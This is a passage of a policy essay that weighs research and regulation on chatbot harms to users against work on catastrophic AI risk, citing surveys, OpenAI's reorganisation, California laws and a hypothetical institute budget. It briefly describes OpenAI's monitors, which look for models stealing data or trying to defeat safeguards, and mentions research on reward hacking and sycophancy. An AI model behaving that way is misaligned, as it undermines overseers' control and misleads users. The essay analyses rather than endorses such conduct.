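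Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans, February 2024 | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, May 2024 | Study 3: 4,800 Americans, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
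| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A dash means the paper reports no such result. An asterisk marks a result that was still statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

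Only one result fits the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Study 3 repeated the test with more people and found a small increase instead. Its reported figures imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's looks unlikely. In Study 1, the existential headlines made people more concerned about immediate harms.

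The paper's title is slightly stronger than its finding that the headlines did not consistently distract anyone. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes too far by treating the distraction claim as simply false.

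Caution is warranted because reading five headlines once is very different from seeing years of news coverage. The participants also worried mainly about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so applying the result to emotional dependence requires a further assumption.

A more basic problem is that ratings don't force anyone to choose. A minister could rate both suicides and engineered pandemics nine out of ten and still have only £10 million to divide between them. Research budgets are also set by a few people, who may respond to different pressures than the public does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

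Attention to chatbot users might even help people who worry about catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner who wants stricter control of advanced models may therefore do better by talking about Adam Raine than about superintelligence. Chatbot users would benefit only if the resulting laws covered them.

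### Staff and money

Showing that one agenda takes money from the other would require several years of both budgets. AI companies rarely publish these figures, so most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, where leaks and incidents have revealed some details.

The two agendas may compete for the people who review flagged conversations, because the same reviewers may have to judge suicidal users and would-be attackers. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account, according to the Wall Street Journal. The company may have many more reviewers, but if it had only 12, each working a 40-hour week and taking ten minutes per conversation, they could read 2,880 conversations a week. The detector in the earlier invented example produced 91,000 flags a week, about 30 times as many. With that many flags, the company would have to decide whether to review threats of violence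 or signs of suicide first.

OpenAI has far more people reading conversations for another purpose. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents to report that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models. International Business Times' summary of the investigation, *Inside Project Lily*, reports that hundreds of contractors do this work. They read anonymised excerpts and rate several possible replies from one to seven, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

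These contractors do part of the work that advocates for chatbot users want. Each excerpt comes with a summary of the user's past interactions, so a contractor might notice that someone had been discussing the same grand theory for weeks. But their job is to choose a better reply for future models, and nothing in the reports suggests that they contact anyone in trouble. They also work on style, including the number of emojis, so it would be wrong to count them all as safety staff. Nor does the number of contractors show that OpenAI cares more about flattery than about attacks.

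Accounts of OpenAI's staff reorganisation in the summer of 2026 conflict. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under one executive in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, prepared to leave. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. That claim appears to rest on unnamed sources.

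*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, also unnamed, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, but they disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team.

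Neither version shows that work on harm to users took resources from work on catastrophe. Constantin reports that nobody appears to have lost a job, and Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that the team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, now concentrates on self-improving AI. Dent's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays the commercial explanation that OpenAI was simplifying its structure. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public. If work on catastrophic risk lost staff or influence, commercial pressure is a more likely cause than competition from research on emotional reliance.

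Computing power is another scarce resource. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

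This monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If OpenAI monitored all the work on a cluster, monitoring would use about a sixth of the total computing, because every 100 units of work would need 20 units of monitoring. If it monitored half the work, the share would be about 9 per cent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the share by describing it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

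OpenAI could have used that computing power to test long conversations for signs of dependence, but also to train larger models or serve more customers. The setback it has acknowledged is to its own progress. It says that the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused one kind of training on upcoming models for two weeks. The evidence from OpenAI therefore suggests that both kinds of safety work compete more with product development than with each other. Reviewers' time could be an exception, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how many reviewers the company has and how they prioritise their work.

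### Two laws in California

California passed separate laws on the two kinds of harm in the autumn of 2025. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 243, as enacted, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind users they know to be children to take breaks. From July 2027, operators must also report to the Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

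Concern about catastrophe didn't stop California from legislating on chatbots that year. This is stronger evidence about laws than a survey could provide, because legislators had to spend time on both bills. But it is one state in one year, and either law might have been stronger without the other. The many chatbot bills introduced in other states in 2026 suggest that California's interest was not unusual.

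An advantage of separate laws is that each report goes to officials who understand the subject. A suicide prevention office can interpret a rise in crisis referrals, and an emergency office is better able to respond to a cyberattack. The laws also differ in enforcement. People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue the operator, whereas the attorney general enforces the penalties in SB 53. This difference makes sense because SB 243 covers harms with identifiable victims, while SB 53 is meant to prevent harm before there are any victims.

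But some harms fall outside both laws. If a ChatGPT user in California carried out a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge, neither law would clearly require OpenAI to report it. SB 243's annual report concerns suicidal users, and eight deaths would be far below SB 53's threshold. A legislature could fill this gap with a rule on credible threats of violence, without merging the two laws.

### Companies: one description of behaviour, two sets of tests

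OpenAI tests for severe and everyday harms separately. Its Preparedness Framework can require safeguards before release because of a result on biological capability, but not because of a score on the baseline tests for emotional reliance.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, combines the two agendas. The October 2025 edition included the goal of preventing serious harm "to users or others". CNA lists the five values in the October 2026 edition as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under harm minimisation, a model would refuse to help a novice make a weapon. Honesty and care would both have given ChatGPT reasons to tell Allan Brooks that his formula was worthless.

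A joint description makes sense because the same model may have to answer both people. It can also reveal conflicts. If a man wants to spend every evening talking to ChatGPT, respect for his agency is a reason to let him, but care for him is a reason to encourage him to see his friends. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models should follow a chain of command rather than decide for themselves which instructions are good for society, so OpenAI has to settle such conflicts in its written guidance or in training. But the Model Spec can't determine how many people work on each problem.

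Anthropic has a similar arrangement. CNA compares the Model Spec to Anthropic's "constitution", a set of written principles that guides the company's models. Anthropic uses its CB-1 and CB-2 levels to decide how much protection a model needs against misuse for weapons. But it searched 1.5 million conversations as research, without setting a rate of distorted beliefs at which it would have to change Claude. Both companies have stronger formal triggers for catastrophic harm than for harm to users.

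### Institutes and a coalition

The UK's AI Security Institute studies some aspects of both kinds of harm and does not sell a chatbot. It runs simulated cyberattacks and funded the experiments on persuasion. Its researchers Africa and Mani found the conflict between reducing reward hacking and reducing sycophancy because they measured both faults in the same models. A team that measured only reward hacking might have recommended consistency training without noticing that it made sycophancy worse.

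The institute's example supports joint testing more than a full merger. A researcher needs no clinical training to check whether a model endorses a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, but would need it to study people recovering from delusions.

Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, is a rare documented case of researchers changing direction. Simona Gandrabur, who heads its AI Safety Studio, told BetaKit that she proposed turning the studio's research towards chatbots that erode users' mental health (*Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*). "I couldn't not work on this problem," she said. The studio is now building guardrails that are independent of the AI companies, along with tests and tools for assessing risk.

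BetaKit doesn't say what the studio would otherwise have studied, so we can't tell whether the change took time away from work on catastrophic risks. Subjects still compete for the staff's time, and in this case the studio chose delusions, a harm to users. Gandrabur says the biggest challenge is the lack of real conversations that show how users drift towards psychosis, often over months. Hiring more researchers would not solve that problem unless users or companies supplied the data.

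The AI Psychological Research Coalition instead brings specialists in one kind of harm together with campaigners. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group and one of the coalition's first backers, announced its launch in February under the name AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The coalition held its first conference in October at the University of North Carolina. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, including mental illness, dependency, relationships and child development. They also planned shared research infrastructure, coordinated funding and a literature review that they would keep updating.

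The Future of Life Institute was not among the backers Fairplay named in February, but it was a partner of the October conference. Critics had said the institute's 2023 pause letter drew attention away from present harms. Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, quotes the institute's mission of steering technology "away from extreme large-scale risks". But at the conference, its chief state affairs officer, Dalia Hashad, called the psychological effects of chatbots a public health emergency.

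The partnership is evidence that an organisation founded to prevent catastrophes can also support work on chatbot users. A critic could say that the institute supports this work because it wants public backing for controls on advanced AI and has found, as Trippenbach and colleagues did, that people respond more to mental health. Both could be true. The published accounts don't include the institute's financial contribution, which would help show how important the work is to it. None of the seven research areas concerns weapons or loss of control, so the coalition remains a programme on harms to users, with a partner from the catastrophic-risk field.

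The coalition's closeness to campaigners may also affect its evidence. SmarterArticles quotes the coalition's literature review, which calls itself "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Campaigners can help researchers find harmed users and get findings to legislators. But a coalition with a partner that already speaks of an emergency may find it awkward to publish a trial showing little harm. It could reduce the risk of bias by registering its studies in advance and committing to publish every result.

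### An illustration: one institute for both

The following design is an illustration with invented budgets and thresholds. Imagine a public institute with $10 million a year to spend on both kinds of harm. It gives $4 million to a team on harm to users and $4 million to a team on catastrophic risk. Another $1 million pays for shared measurement staff, and the last $1 million is for emergencies and problems that concern both teams. The institute works like this:

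1. **Intake.** One office receives reports from users, doctors, companies and courts, as well as threat models from researchers. It merges duplicates, records how strong the evidence is, and sends each case to one team or both.
2. **Ranking.** Each team ranks its own harms and spends its own budget, so nobody has to decide how many cases of dependence equal a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic.
3. **Measurement.** The shared staff design trials, check detectors and test every proposed safeguard for side effects on the other team's problems.
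4. **Transfer.** A harm moves to the catastrophic team if the best estimate exceeds 1,000 deaths a year and most of those deaths would come before anyone could detect the problem and correct it. It moves back if new evidence contradicts either condition. Its funding moves with it for a year, so neither team can save money by giving away an expensive problem.

The transfer rule needs the timing condition because even a very small risk to each user could cause 1,000 deaths among 900 million chatbot users. But the catastrophic team's main tool is to require safeguards before release, which is most valuable when a response after release would come too late.

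Reports of emotional reliance would probably reach the intake office by several routes. The office might receive accounts from support groups, as well as OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or about 1.35 million people, show signs of heightened attachment. It would record the signs as common but the harm as uncertain, because many of those people may be no worse off for using ChatGPT.

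Suppose the user team estimates that the chatbot seriously harms one in 50 of these users, or 27,000 people, through reliance. It also estimates that badly handled suicidal crises harm 3,000 people, and counts each case as 20 times as serious. Crises score 60,000 and reliance scores 27,000, so reliance ranks second and receives $1 million. It might have received nothing in a single ranking by severity, because the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked overreliance and unsafe use only 20th of 24 risks by severity.

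The team's first problem is finding out whether reliance is getting worse. Suppose serious dependence doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of users. By a standard formula, the institute would need to survey about 16,000 people before the change and 16,000 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At $20 a person, one survey would cost $320,000 and four a year $1.28 million, more than the entire measurement budget. If the money came from the budget for shared staff, those staff would have to abandon their work for the catastrophic team. If the institute surveyed only 2,000 people each time, it would expect three cases before the change and six after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

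The user team could instead pay for two surveys a year out of its $1 million reliance budget. That would protect the other team's measurement work, but the institute might not notice a change for six months.

That delay affects the transfer rule. Suppose later research suggests that reliance causes 4,500 deaths a year, above the threshold of 1,000. If dependence usually takes two years to become dangerous, the surveys would give the developer time to change the chatbot, and reliance should stay with the user team. If a new version can cause serious harm within weeks, most of the deaths might come before the next survey. Under the rule, reliance would then move to the catastrophic team, which could call for tests of long conversations before release. The catastrophic team would still need the user team's clinicians to design those tests.

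The decision would depend on two uncertain numbers. The estimate of 4,500 deaths might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and how quickly dependence becomes dangerous may be unknown. Team leaders might also favour whichever estimate brought them a larger budget. Outside experts should therefore make the decision and publish their reasons, including what evidence would change their minds.

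Reserved budgets protect research on harms to users from being cut after a frightening cyberattack, but they also slow the response if the attack reveals a real and growing danger. The $1 million reserve would pay for an early response, and the institute could move up to $500,000 between the teams each year. These amounts might still be too small for an emergency, but with a higher limit on transfers, a reaction to one year's headlines could undo work that takes several years.

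The intake office could fail before any of this happened. If companies refused to share their records, the office would hear mainly about harms that users or their families had recognised. Few cases of reliance would reach it, so the user team would rank reliance too low.
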